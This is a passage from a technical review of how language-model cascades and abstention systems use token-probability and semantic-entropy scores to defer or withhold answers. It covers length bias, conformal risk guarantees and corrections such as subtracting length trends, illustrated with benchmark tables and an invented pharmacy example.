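$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p_l \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p_l \qquad s_{\alpha} = \text{quantile}_{\alpha}(\ln p_1, \dots, \ln p_L)$$

The sum and the average are the negatives of the summed and averaged scores, so low values lead to deferral. The quantile is the log-probability of the least likely token at $\alpha = 0$ and the median log-probability at $\alpha = 0.5$. If five tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their log-probabilities have a sum of −1.88, an average of −0.38, a minimum of −1.20 and a median of −0.11.

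Gupta and colleagues' 2024 paper was the first systematic study of these deferral rules for language models. In its main tests, FLAN-T5 Base deferred to FLAN-T5 Large on 17 datasets. For each rule, they plotted a deferral curve, which shows the quality of the whole system as the share of deferred questions rises from 0 to 100%. On average, random deferral gives a straight line from the small model's quality to the large model's. The area under the curve summarises a rule's performance. If the small model gets 40% of questions right and the large one 60%, random deferral has an area of 0.50, and a rule with an area of 0.53 is 6% better.

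On French-to-English translation, the sum deferred long outputs too readily and the average deferred short ones too readily. Neither was the better choice everywhere, as these changes in area relative to random deferral show:

| Dataset | Sum | Average | Lowest token | Quantile 0.4 | Quantile 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +4.8% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
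| French–English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| German–French translation | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.3% | +1.5% | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.0% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| Sentence-pair classification (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +5.1% | +7.3% | +10.4% |

The TriviaQA percentages look large partly because both models were weak. Random deferral had an area of about 0.084, so the two models' accuracies averaged 8.4%, and the sum's 13.1% deficit is about one percentage point. With accuracy this low, most questions that were hard for the small model were probably too hard for the large one as well, so deferring them gained nothing. That can't fully explain why the sum did worse than random deferral, because the average used the same token probabilities and did better than random. The reference answers averaged four tokens,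 so length can matter even when answers are short.

MNLI has only three labels, but they also differ in token length. Every answer on BoolQ and IMDb is a single token, so the sum, the average and the quantiles gave identical results.

### Why the best rule also defers longer outputs

To see how much the rules should depend on length, Gupta and colleagues built an oracle for French-to-English translation that ranked outputs by the difference in quality between the two models' translations. They measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric trained on human judgements. The oracle also tended to defer longer outputs, though less strongly than the sum did. The small model's longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over, which a larger model could correct.

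Length is therefore partly informative here, which probably helps explain why the sum beat the average. The small model's BLEURT scores correlated at −0.20 with the length of its output. That correlation alone would not justify deferring long outputs, because the large model's was nearly the same, at −0.21. The oracle gives better evidence because it compares the two models on the same sentence.

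Different quantiles detect different failures. The lowest token probability finds repetitions and the "??" that the small model printed for characters it could not produce. Deferring by the 0.8 quantile tends to send short outputs to the larger model. Which of these failures matters more depends on the dataset, so no fixed quantile worked well everywhere. Of the fixed rules in the table, the 0.8 quantile was the best on MNLI and German–French translation and the worst on the Swahili questions.

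### A learned deferral rule

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to combine the scores. Its inputs are the quantiles, sum and average of the token log-probabilities. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it learns to predict whether the small model is wrong and the large model right. For translation, it learns to predict the difference in BLEURT between the two models' translations. Both models must run on the training examples, but after training the network uses only the small model's output.

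The learned rule matched or beat the sum, the average and the three quantiles in the table on 10 of the 17 datasets, and it was close behind on most of the others. The clearest exceptions were the Swahili and Indonesian questions, where the sum did better (in Indonesian, +7.4% for the sum against +2.2% for the learned rule). Those sets had about 3,600 training examples each, compared with roughly 10,000 for most of the others, so the network may have had too little training data.

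The network performed poorly in many cases when given the raw token probabilities instead, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The tenth token of one answer has no particular relation to the tenth token of another, but the lowest or median probability means the same thing in both.

Deferral improved further on several tasks when the network received the large model's representation of the first token, taken from an early layer, along with the small model's final representations. The gain over random deferral rose from 15.5% to 19.6% on TriviaQA and from 10.4% to 12.2% on MNLI. French-to-English translation did not improve, perhaps because the first token's representation contains little information about a long output. Computing that representation also requires extra computation, although less than running the whole large model.

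### Cascades in which averaging works better

Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about averages. They fine-tuned a small model, PaLM-2 Gecko, to work with a larger one, PaLM-2 Otter, which stayed fixed during this training. In the simplest version, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \ln p_S(y_i)$$

where $p_S(y_i)$ is the small model's probability for the correct token, and $a_i$ is 1 if either model ranks that token first and 0 otherwise. The small model therefore spends no effort on tokens that neither model can predict. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, this raised the cascade's accuracy by about 2 percentage points at a fixed computing budget.

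Wang and colleagues then compared six ways of turning token scores into a deferral decision: the average, sum, minimum, maximum, and the 0.4 and 0.8 quantiles. The average worked best on both SuperGLUE and translation, and the 0.4 quantile was comparable. Their special training is probably not the only reason the average did better, because it also generally beat the minimum when they trained the small model in the ordinary way.

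The mix of tasks may matter more. Gupta and colleagues evaluated one task at a time, while Wang and colleagues pooled several tasks under one threshold, including translation in both directions between English and Chinese, Japanese or Russian. If translations into one language take more tokens, a score summed over tokens will tend to defer more of them, whatever their quality. Fine-tuning may also have reduced the repetitions that made long outputs from FLAN-T5 worth deferring. Wang and colleagues tested neither explanation.

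Results with newer models are mixed. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models and measured how much they gained over the best single model at the same budget. With two-model cascades, length-normalised probability gained more than minimum token probability on four of five benchmarks, for example 6.6 against 5.8 percentage points on a set of coding problems. On TriviaQA, the fifth, it gained less, at 6.0 against 6.5. The average had beaten the minimum by a wide margin on TriviaQA in the FLAN-T5 cascade, so a rule chosen for a dataset with one pair of models may be wrong for another pair. Bouchard did not test a plain sum.

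Comparing whole answers avoids token scores. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, run several small models and defer to Llama 3.1 70B when their answers differ in meaning. Using 40% of the large model's compute, the best cascade of this kind scored 0.843 on SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage, against 0.823 for the best token-based cascade. On TriviaQA, the token-based cascade was ahead, 0.776 to 0.750. The differences on news summaries and French-to-English translation were at most 0.003.

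### An error the large model can fix

Semantic entropy also measures agreement, but between several answers from one model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested it as a signal for deferral in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They had Gemma 3 1B answer 250 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K ten times each, and used Gemma 3 12B as the large model. They extracted the final answer from each sample and computed the counted version of semantic entropy, which uses only the group sizes. They took the largest group's answer as the small model's answer.

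They measured AUROC for three different questions about each problem:

| Score | Is the small model wrong? | Would the large model fix it? | Is the large model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Averaged score | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Question difficulty | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors well, and a second sample of 150 problems gave almost the same AUROC (0.863). It was worse at detecting the errors that deferral would fix, with an AUROC of 0.734 in the main sample and 0.648 in the second.

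The difference arises because the small model can be just as unsure when the large model would also fail. The small model got 62.8% of the 250 problems wrong, and both models failed on 42.8%, so the large model could fix fewer than a third of the small model's errors. Even a signal that ranked every one of those errors above every correct answer would have an AUROC of only 0.73 for finding the fixable ones if it ordered the errors at random.

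Bouchard derives how much a score gains over random deferral from its relation to both models. For a two-model cascade, the area between the deferral curve and the random line is

$$G = a_S(1-a_S)\left(A_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_L(1-a_L)\left(A_L - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_L$ are the accuracies of the small and large models. $A_S$ is the AUROC of the small model's score for predicting its own errors, and $A_L$ is the AUROC of the same score for predicting the large model's errors. The second term is a penalty for deferring questions that the large model also gets wrong.

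In the GSM8K test, the small model was right 37.2% of the time and the large model 48.4%. For semantic entropy, the formula gives 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, a gain of about 5 percentage points averaged over all deferral rates. The averaged score detects the small model's errors far less well, but it gains 3.7 points because it barely predicts the large model's errors, which keeps its penalty close to zero. The difference in gain between the two scores is therefore smaller than their AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.647 suggest.

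Bouchard used simulated scores to test the effect of shared difficulty. Every score predicted the current model's errors with an AUROC of 0.9, but some also reflected how many of the other models failed on the question. On all five benchmarks, the more a score reflected the other models' failures, the smaller its gain over random deferral at the first step of the cascade. The gain fell from 4.5 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, and from 3.9 to −1.1 on competition mathematics, which is worse than random deferral.

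A deferral rule can also learn the difference between the models directly. Bouchard trained one set of rules to predict whether the current model was right, and another to predict how much the next model would improve on it. Both used the same numerical representations of the question and answer. The rules trained on improvement gained more on four of the five benchmarks, including coding problems, where they gained 7.3 percentage points compared with 4.7 for the other set. The two sets were nearly equal on MMLU.

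No score can help when neither model has the facts. Pishehvar and colleagues abandoned PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, after a pilot in which both models failed on 72% of the questions. To answer those questions, the system needed a way to look up the facts.

Sending a doubtful answer back for more work can lower accuracy. Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, used semantic entropy and a related score to decide when a coordinating model should ask again or consult another model. Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps. But it fell from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA, where the extra rounds corrected few errors and overturned many right answers.

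### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

Before testing on GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues had what looked like a similar success on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another on the same 96 problems. Scoring each problem by its difficulty alone, defined as the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. Sampling ten answers therefore gave no detectable improvement over a score that a simple text-matching rule can compute from the question.

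A difficulty baseline is easy to compute here because the researchers built difficulty into the questions. For GSM8K, they counted the calculation lines in each reference solution. Semantic entropy beat this baseline by 0.222, even though the baseline relies on a reference solution that a system in use would not have. However, the line count is a crude measure of difficulty that predicted errors only moderately well, so a better estimate might close some of the gap.

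Difficulty was almost useless for finding errors that the large model would fix (0.522 on GSM8K). The small model solves the easy problems and both models fail on the hardest, so deferral helps most in between. A baseline that ranks problems from easy to hard cannot represent this. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore also scored each problem by how often deferral helped on problems of similar difficulty, but this did no better on GSM8K (0.499).

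On the generated problems, the averaged score was worse than guessing at predicting the small model's errors, with AUROCs of 0.431 and 0.433. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest dilution as the cause, because the model writes longer working for harder problems. They did not test this explanation, and the results are also compatible with chance.

Length may also have affected the GSM8K results, because the limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut off some long solutions. If so, the extraction step would have taken the last number before the cutoff as the answer, and the sampled answers would have disagreed partly because of the truncation. A higher limit could then change both the error rate and the AUROC.

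### What sampling costs

Semantic entropy needs $k$ answers from the small model before the system can decide anything, including for questions it does not defer. Let one small-model answer cost 1 unit and one large-model answer $\gamma$ units, and let $r$ be the share of questions deferred. The cascade costs $k + r\gamma$ per question, and always using the large model costs $\gamma$. The cascade is therefore cheaper only if

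$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

A cascade that draws ten samples from the small model and defers 56% of questions saves money only if the large model costs at least 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated from the models' sizes that it cost 12 times as much, so their cascade cost 16.7 units per question, 39% more than the 12 units for always using the large model. The cascade was more accurate, at 52.8% against 48.4%, because it kept some of the small model's right answers to questions that the large model would have got wrong.

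Five samples were enough to reverse this. AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.865, about the same as with ten samples in that round of tests, but fell to 0.791 with three. With five samples and 55% of questions deferred, the cascade used 11.6 units and answered 52.0% of questions correctly. Combining semantic entropy with the averaged score reduced this to 9.8 units at 50.8% accuracy. Some of the benefit of sampling comes from voting rather than from better deferral, since the small model's own accuracy rose from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten.

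A token score needs only one answer, so at the same 56% deferral rate it saves money whenever the large model costs more than 2.3 times as much as the small one. With three samples, the averaged token score was slightly better than semantic entropy at finding errors the large model would fix (0.658 against 0.630), although a difference that small could be chance. Pishehvar and colleagues took the averaged score from an answer in the largest group, so a cascade that generates only one answer might do somewhat worse.

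## Abstaining or referring to a person under a biased threshold

People can check only a limited number of answers in a day, while a larger model can take as many deferred questions as the operator will pay for. When a system refers doubtful cases to people, length bias in the uncertainty score affects which answers they check and which reach users unchecked.

None of the studies described here reports a deployed referral system's errors by answer length or measures how length bias affects reviewers' workload. Any account of how the bias harms a safety policy is therefore partly inferred from benchmarks. An invented example makes the steps of that inference easier to check.

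### One threshold, two lengths of answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. Of 1,000 questions, half get short answers and half get long ones, and 10% of the answers in each group are wrong. The system withholds the 200 answers with the highest averaged scores and sends them to a pharmacist.

| | Short answers | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
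| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Withheld | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Withheld and wrong | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Shown | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Shown and wrong | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Selective risk | 3.1% | 9.4% | 6.9% |

The average risk is 6.9%, but it differs threefold between short and long answers. For long answers, the threshold barely lowers the risk from the 10% that would result from showing every answer.

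Vashurin and colleagues found a bias in the same direction on school arithmetic, where averaged uncertainty scores fell as answers got longer, even though accuracy fell too. The size of the bias in this example is invented. If the scores were summed instead of averaged, the pharmacist's queue would probably fill with long answers.

Assuming equal error rates for short and long answers may also make the averaged score look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tended to be longer than correct ones. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors were in short answers and 70 in long ones, and the threshold still caught 80% of the short errors and 10% of the long ones. Customers would then see 69 wrong answers instead of 55.

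### What the reviewers would see

Of the 200 answers sent to the pharmacist, 155 are correct, and 140 of those are short. More than three-quarters of the reviews therefore go to answers that were safe to show.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared abstention scores on three sets of factual questions, using three models of about 8 billion parameters. At the same coverage, 59% of the answers withheld using mean log-probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. If people had reviewed the withheld answers, 41 of every 100 would have been correct with mean log-probability and 15 with semantic entropy. The comparison doesn't separate short answers from long ones, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from length.

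The pharmacist would be unlikely to notice the bias from the cases in the queue. About 22% of the withheld short answers are wrong and 25% of the withheld long ones, which looks even-handed. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula that explains how this can happen. For a system that withholds answers but does not change them, selective risk is

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,q$$

where $r_0$ is the error rate before withholding, $c$ is coverage and $q$ is the share of withheld answers that are wrong. For long answers, this gives 0.10/0.96 − (0.04/0.96) × 0.25, or 9.4%. For short answers, it gives 0.10/0.64 − (0.36/0.64) × 0.22, or about 3.1%. The values of $q$ are almost equal, and the difference in risk comes from how many answers the system withholds in each group.

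To find the missed errors, someone has to check answers that the system did show. If they checked at random, they would find one error in about every 11 long answers and one in every 32 short ones.

The number of referrals also depends on the mix of answer lengths. If 80% of the answers were short and nothing else changed, the system would refer 296 cases instead of 200. A team with time for 200 would have to leave 96 customers waiting or send them unchecked answers.

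### When a prompt or a model changes the answers

Suppose instead that the chain adds an instruction to explain each answer, and 80% of the answers become long. If the system still withholds 36% of short answers and 4% of long ones, it refers 72 short and 32 long answers, and the share withheld falls from 20% to 10.4%. The assistant is still wrong on 10% of questions, though a manager could easily take the shorter queue as a sign that it had improved. The number of wrong answers shown to customers rises from 55 to 76, and selective risk rises from 6.9% to 8.5%.

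This calculation keeps the behaviour of each group fixed. In practice, a new prompt can also change what a given score means. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers set a threshold to keep selective risk below 10% under an ordinary prompt, then applied it under two others:

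| Prompt | Risk, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Risk, new threshold | Coverage, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Changing the tone made little difference, but asking for reasoning raised the risk to twice the limit. The paper attributes this to higher entropy under the reasoning prompt. Higher entropy scores would explain why the system answered fewer questions, but on their own they should make a fixed threshold stricter. The rise in risk means that answers with the same score had become more likely to be wrong. Because the score covered only the chosen option, this is evidence that thresholds become unreliable when a prompt changes, but not that answer length was the cause.

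Retraining a model can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to answer more accurately, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every test. But for Llama 3.1 8B, mean log-probability and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that uses the model's internal state was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it afterward. An operator who installs a more accurate model but keeps the old threshold could lose part of the benefit without noticing.

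### Errors that come after the trigger

Some systems judge an answer from its opening, so they can stop before finishing a bad one. *The First Token Knows* (2026) defines a score of this kind. It skips punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most likely candidates for the first token with real content, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then converts their entropy to a confidence with the linear formula used in speech recognition, with ln 100 as the maximum entropy. This token may contain most of the relevant uncertainty when the answer is a single name, but in a page of advice the score ignores everything after the first content word.

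Errors in long outputs often come late. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise long documents, divided each summary into five equal parts, and used an automatic checker to score how well the source supported each fact. I averaged their results for Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles over eight document lengths, and the mean score was 0.75 in the first fifth and 0.62 in the last.

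The decline was steeper in some fields. In summaries of medical papers from PubMed, the score fell below 0.5 towards the end of the longest outputs. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so a weak ending is not inherent to summarising. Mistral 7B was an exception among the models, averaging 0.80 in the first fifth and 0.82 in the last.

Yang and colleagues did not test an early trigger, so we can only infer that it would miss many of these errors. Late mistakes may also look more confident than early ones, as in image captions.

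In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, however, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that part of an answer was often enough to estimate its uncertainty. They tested this on questions about conversations, news articles and medical records. Their method scores each token by the size of its largest logits, keeps the few highest-scoring tokens, and stops generation once no new token has entered that group for a set number of steps.

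Answers to such questions are usually short, so the scored part may already have contained the key fact. Zhu and colleagues also prove that stopping early does little harm if the remaining tokens would hardly change the estimate. A discharge summary whose only error is a wrong dose in the last line may not meet that condition.

### A guarantee on the average error rate

An operator can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one method. The operator labels a calibration set of answers as right or wrong, computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers that each threshold would accept, and picks the largest threshold whose bound is within the limit $\alpha$. The guarantee is

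$$P\big(R(\hat\tau) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad R(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \le \tau)$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the chosen threshold and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, often 5%. The outer probability is over the random choice of calibration questions, and the guarantee requires future questions to come from the same mix. The bound is higher than the observed error rate. For 55 errors in 800 answers (6.9%), the 95% bound is about 8.5%, so an operator with a limit of 7% would need a lower threshold than the one in the pharmacy case.

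Even with exact error rates, the guarantee covers only an average. If $g$ stands for a length group and $R_g$ for its selective risk, then

$$R(\tau) = \sum_g P(g \mid s(x) \le \tau)\,R_g(\tau)$$

In the pharmacy case, this is 0.4 × 3.1% + 0.6 × 9.4% = 6.9%, which is within a limit of 7% although long answers exceed it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) writes the limit in a form that shows where the slack comes from:

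$$E[Z] - \alpha E[S] \le 0$$

$S$ is 1 when the system answers and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is 1 when it answers wrongly. At $\alpha = 0.07$, short answers contribute 0.010 − 0.07 × 0.32 = −0.0124 and long answers contribute 0.045 − 0.07 × 0.48 = +0.0114. The total is −0.001, so the system passes because the short answers' error rate is far enough below $\alpha$ to offset the long answers' excess errors.

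A guarantee for every length group would require $R_g(\hat\tau) \le \alpha$ for each $g$, which a bound on the average does not imply. With enough labelled answers, an operator can meet this requirement for a few groups by setting a separate threshold for each. This is harder for rare lengths, because certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 29 accepted calibration answers in the group, with no errors (0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047).

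No method can extend this to every individual question without further assumptions. The theory is clearest for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers $C(X)$ that should contain the true answer $Y$. The standard guarantee is the first of these statements, and a guarantee for each question would be the second:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\qquad P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } x$$

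*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that conditional coverage, which must hold for each input rather than only on average, cannot be guaranteed exactly from a finite sample without additional assumptions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) explains that insisting on it usually produces a prediction set too large to be informative. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) likewise warns that its guarantee for medical exam questions does not hold separately for each subject.

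*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a standard method jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks. The method reached its target on average but not within each category.

A guarantee that holds on average can also fail when the mix of questions changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a 10% limit on risk, then tested it on a mix that was half hard questions. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 trials with Qwen3-4B, 32% with Llama 3.1 8B and 15% with Gemma 3 4B. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%.

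The researchers defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have exaggerated the failure. When they defined it by another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. Even with no change in the mix, it failed in 9% to 11% of trials, above the intended 5%. The groups differed in difficulty rather than length, so applying the result to answer length is an inference, though the arithmetic of averages is the same.

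### Evidence from clinical questions

Arguments for abstention often use medicine as an example, and the clinical evidence shows large differences between groups. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. Each model wrote a long answer that included the letter of the option it chose. The averaged and summed scores both generally did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones, and semantic entropy did best overall.

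Dilution may have contributed to this result. The token scores covered the whole written answer, while semantic entropy used only the options chosen in ten sampled responses, so the wording and length of the explanation did not directly affect it. But the methods also differ in how many answers they use, and Testoni and Calixto did not compare answers of different lengths.

An overall error rate can obscure poor accuracy in a small specialty. In their breakdown by specialty, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of speech-language pathology questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The speech-language questions make up only 7% of the set, so even if a system showed every answer to them, the errors would add just 5 percentage points to its overall error rate.

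The prompt can also change how closely abstention follows uncertainty. In *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025) added an "abstain" option to medical multiple-choice questions and removed key facts from some of them. They measured uncertainty by how many options a conformal method kept. Models generally abstained more when it kept more options, but asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened this link. The scored answers were single tokens, so the study did not test the effect of answer length.

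### Models trained to abstain

A model can also learn to abstain without an external threshold, but length bias can then enter through the training labels. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question. If the answers' semantic entropy was above a threshold, the training label became "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the label was the model's usual answer. This reduced hallucination rates by up to 30.1% for sentence-length answers and up to 8.7% for short ones, compared with two earlier methods.

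One of the earlier methods treats every distinct wording as a different answer. If a model states the same fact in ten differently worded sentences, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. That is above every threshold in Tjandra and colleagues' tests, so the model would learn to refuse a question it can answer. Semantic entropy is less prone to this, but it can still split long answers into too many groups. Such errors could teach a model to refuse questions with long answers, though this is an inference. If so, the operator would have to retrain the model to correct it.

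Training also gives the operator less control over the number of referrals. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstention a reward in between. They trained versions with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. A clinic that lost half its reviewers could not rely on changing the abstention reward to halve its referrals.

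TruthRL did better than a threshold mainly because it gave better answers. On average, 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, nearly the same share as for semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added an external threshold. When the threshold was applied to the classifier that reads the model's internal state, selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and the operator could still adjust the threshold.

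A model may answer a question even when its reasoning trace identifies that information is missing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two reasoning models questions with essential information missing, including medical cases. They used another language model to check whether each reasoning trace identified the missing information.

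| Model | Recognised missing information | Abstained | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 72.4% |

Before training, the models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had recognised the gap. The training made them state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it wasn't. Afterwards, they abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they recognised a gap. The training also lowered accuracy on answerable questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

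The training also halved the average length of the DeepSeek model's responses to answerable questions, from 1,687 tokens to 845, and cut Qwen's from 2,659 to 810. Gu and colleagues report that average token entropy on questions with missing information rose from 0.36 to 0.63. An operator who had set a threshold on summed or averaged scores before this training would need to set it again.

Wen and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether learned abstention generalises across subjects. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger or more accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining, so an operator can't assume that upgrading the model will improve abstention.

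### A biased score against no score

Many operators must choose between a biased score and no score. In the pharmacy case, the risk would be 10% whether the operator showed every answer or withheld 200 at random. Random referral would catch about 20 errors, while referral by the biased score catches 45. Among long answers, using the score catches five errors in 20 referrals, compared with two for random choice. After the shift to longer answers, the risk with the biased score is 8.5%, still below 10%.

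Benchmarks support this reply. In the science-question tests, a simple threshold, which carried no guarantee, withheld about a tenth of the answers and lowered the error rate from 12.6% to 8.7% for Qwen3-4B, from 17.6% to 13.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22.3% to 18.8% for Gemma 3 4B. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts and computed the entropy of the final answers. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, far from perfect but better than guessing.

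The reply has limits, because a biased score can do worse than random choice, as the summed score did on trivia questions in one of the cascades. People may also trust an answer more because it has passed a filter. The pharmacy's threshold stops only five of the 50 wrong long answers. If staff would have spotted six of the other 45 without the score, but let them through because the system had approved them, customers who get long answers would be worse off than with no score.

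## Corrections and what each one removes

The most common correction for length bias is to divide the score by output length, but this can remove too much. *UMAS* scored the final outputs of systems in which several language models discuss a question. The summed score had a higher AUROC than the averaged score in 19 of 20 combinations of system, model and benchmark. With GPT-4o mini, the mean AUROC was 0.615 for the summed score and 0.535 for the averaged score. One possible reason is that longer outputs were wrong more often, in which case dividing by length discarded useful information.

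### Subtracting the length trend

UNCERTAINTY-LINE, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed alongside their measurements of length trends, corrects a finished score. The operator collects outputs from one task, records each output's score $u$ and length $L$, and fits a straight line:

$$\hat u(L) = \alpha L + \beta$$

The corrected score is $u - \hat u(L)$, which measures how uncertain an output is compared with others of its length. This correction needs no labels and no more access to the model than the original score does.

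If quality also varies with length, subtracting the whole trend discards informative length. The operator then labels some outputs, fits a second line to their quality, $\hat q(L) = \delta L + \gamma$, and subtracts that as well:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat u(L) - \hat q(L)$$

Subtracting predicted quality raises the uncertainty of outputs whose length usually goes with poor quality. Suppose the fitted lines are $\hat u = 0.2 + 0.05L$ and $\hat q = 0.95 - 0.01L$:

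| | 10-token output | 40-token output |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| Score predicted from length | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| After subtracting the length trend | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy predicted from length | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| After restoring the quality trend | −0.75 | −0.65 |

The longer output has the higher raw uncertainty score. Subtracting the length trend reverses the order, and adding the quality trend back restores the original order. The negative values are harmless because only the order of the scores matters, but the operator has to choose a new threshold.

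The outcome also depends on the scale of the uncertainty scores. If every uncertainty score were ten times larger, the corrected scores before the last step would be 1 and −1, and the quality trend would be too small to change their order. The operator therefore has to put uncertainty and quality on comparable scales, and the choice of scales determines how much length affects the order.

### Results by task and model

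For translation, Vashurin and colleagues subtracted only the length trend. For summaries and arithmetic, they also restored the quality trend. They compared the highest prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) among seven uncertainty scores before correction with the highest after it. The translation figures below are averages over eight test sets, with COMET as the quality metric:

| Model | Translation | News summaries (XSum) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
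|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.466 → 0.551 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.434 → 0.474 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.475 → 0.525 | not tested | not tested |

The gain depends heavily on the score. These are average increases in PRR:

| Score | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | Summaries | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
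| Averaged score | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

On arithmetic, the correction did not improve the summed score, because that score already rose with length as accuracy fell. The averaged score and mean token entropy fell with length before the correction and rose with it afterward. Both improved, but part of their gain may come from length alone, because restoring the quality trend adds length to the score as a predictor.

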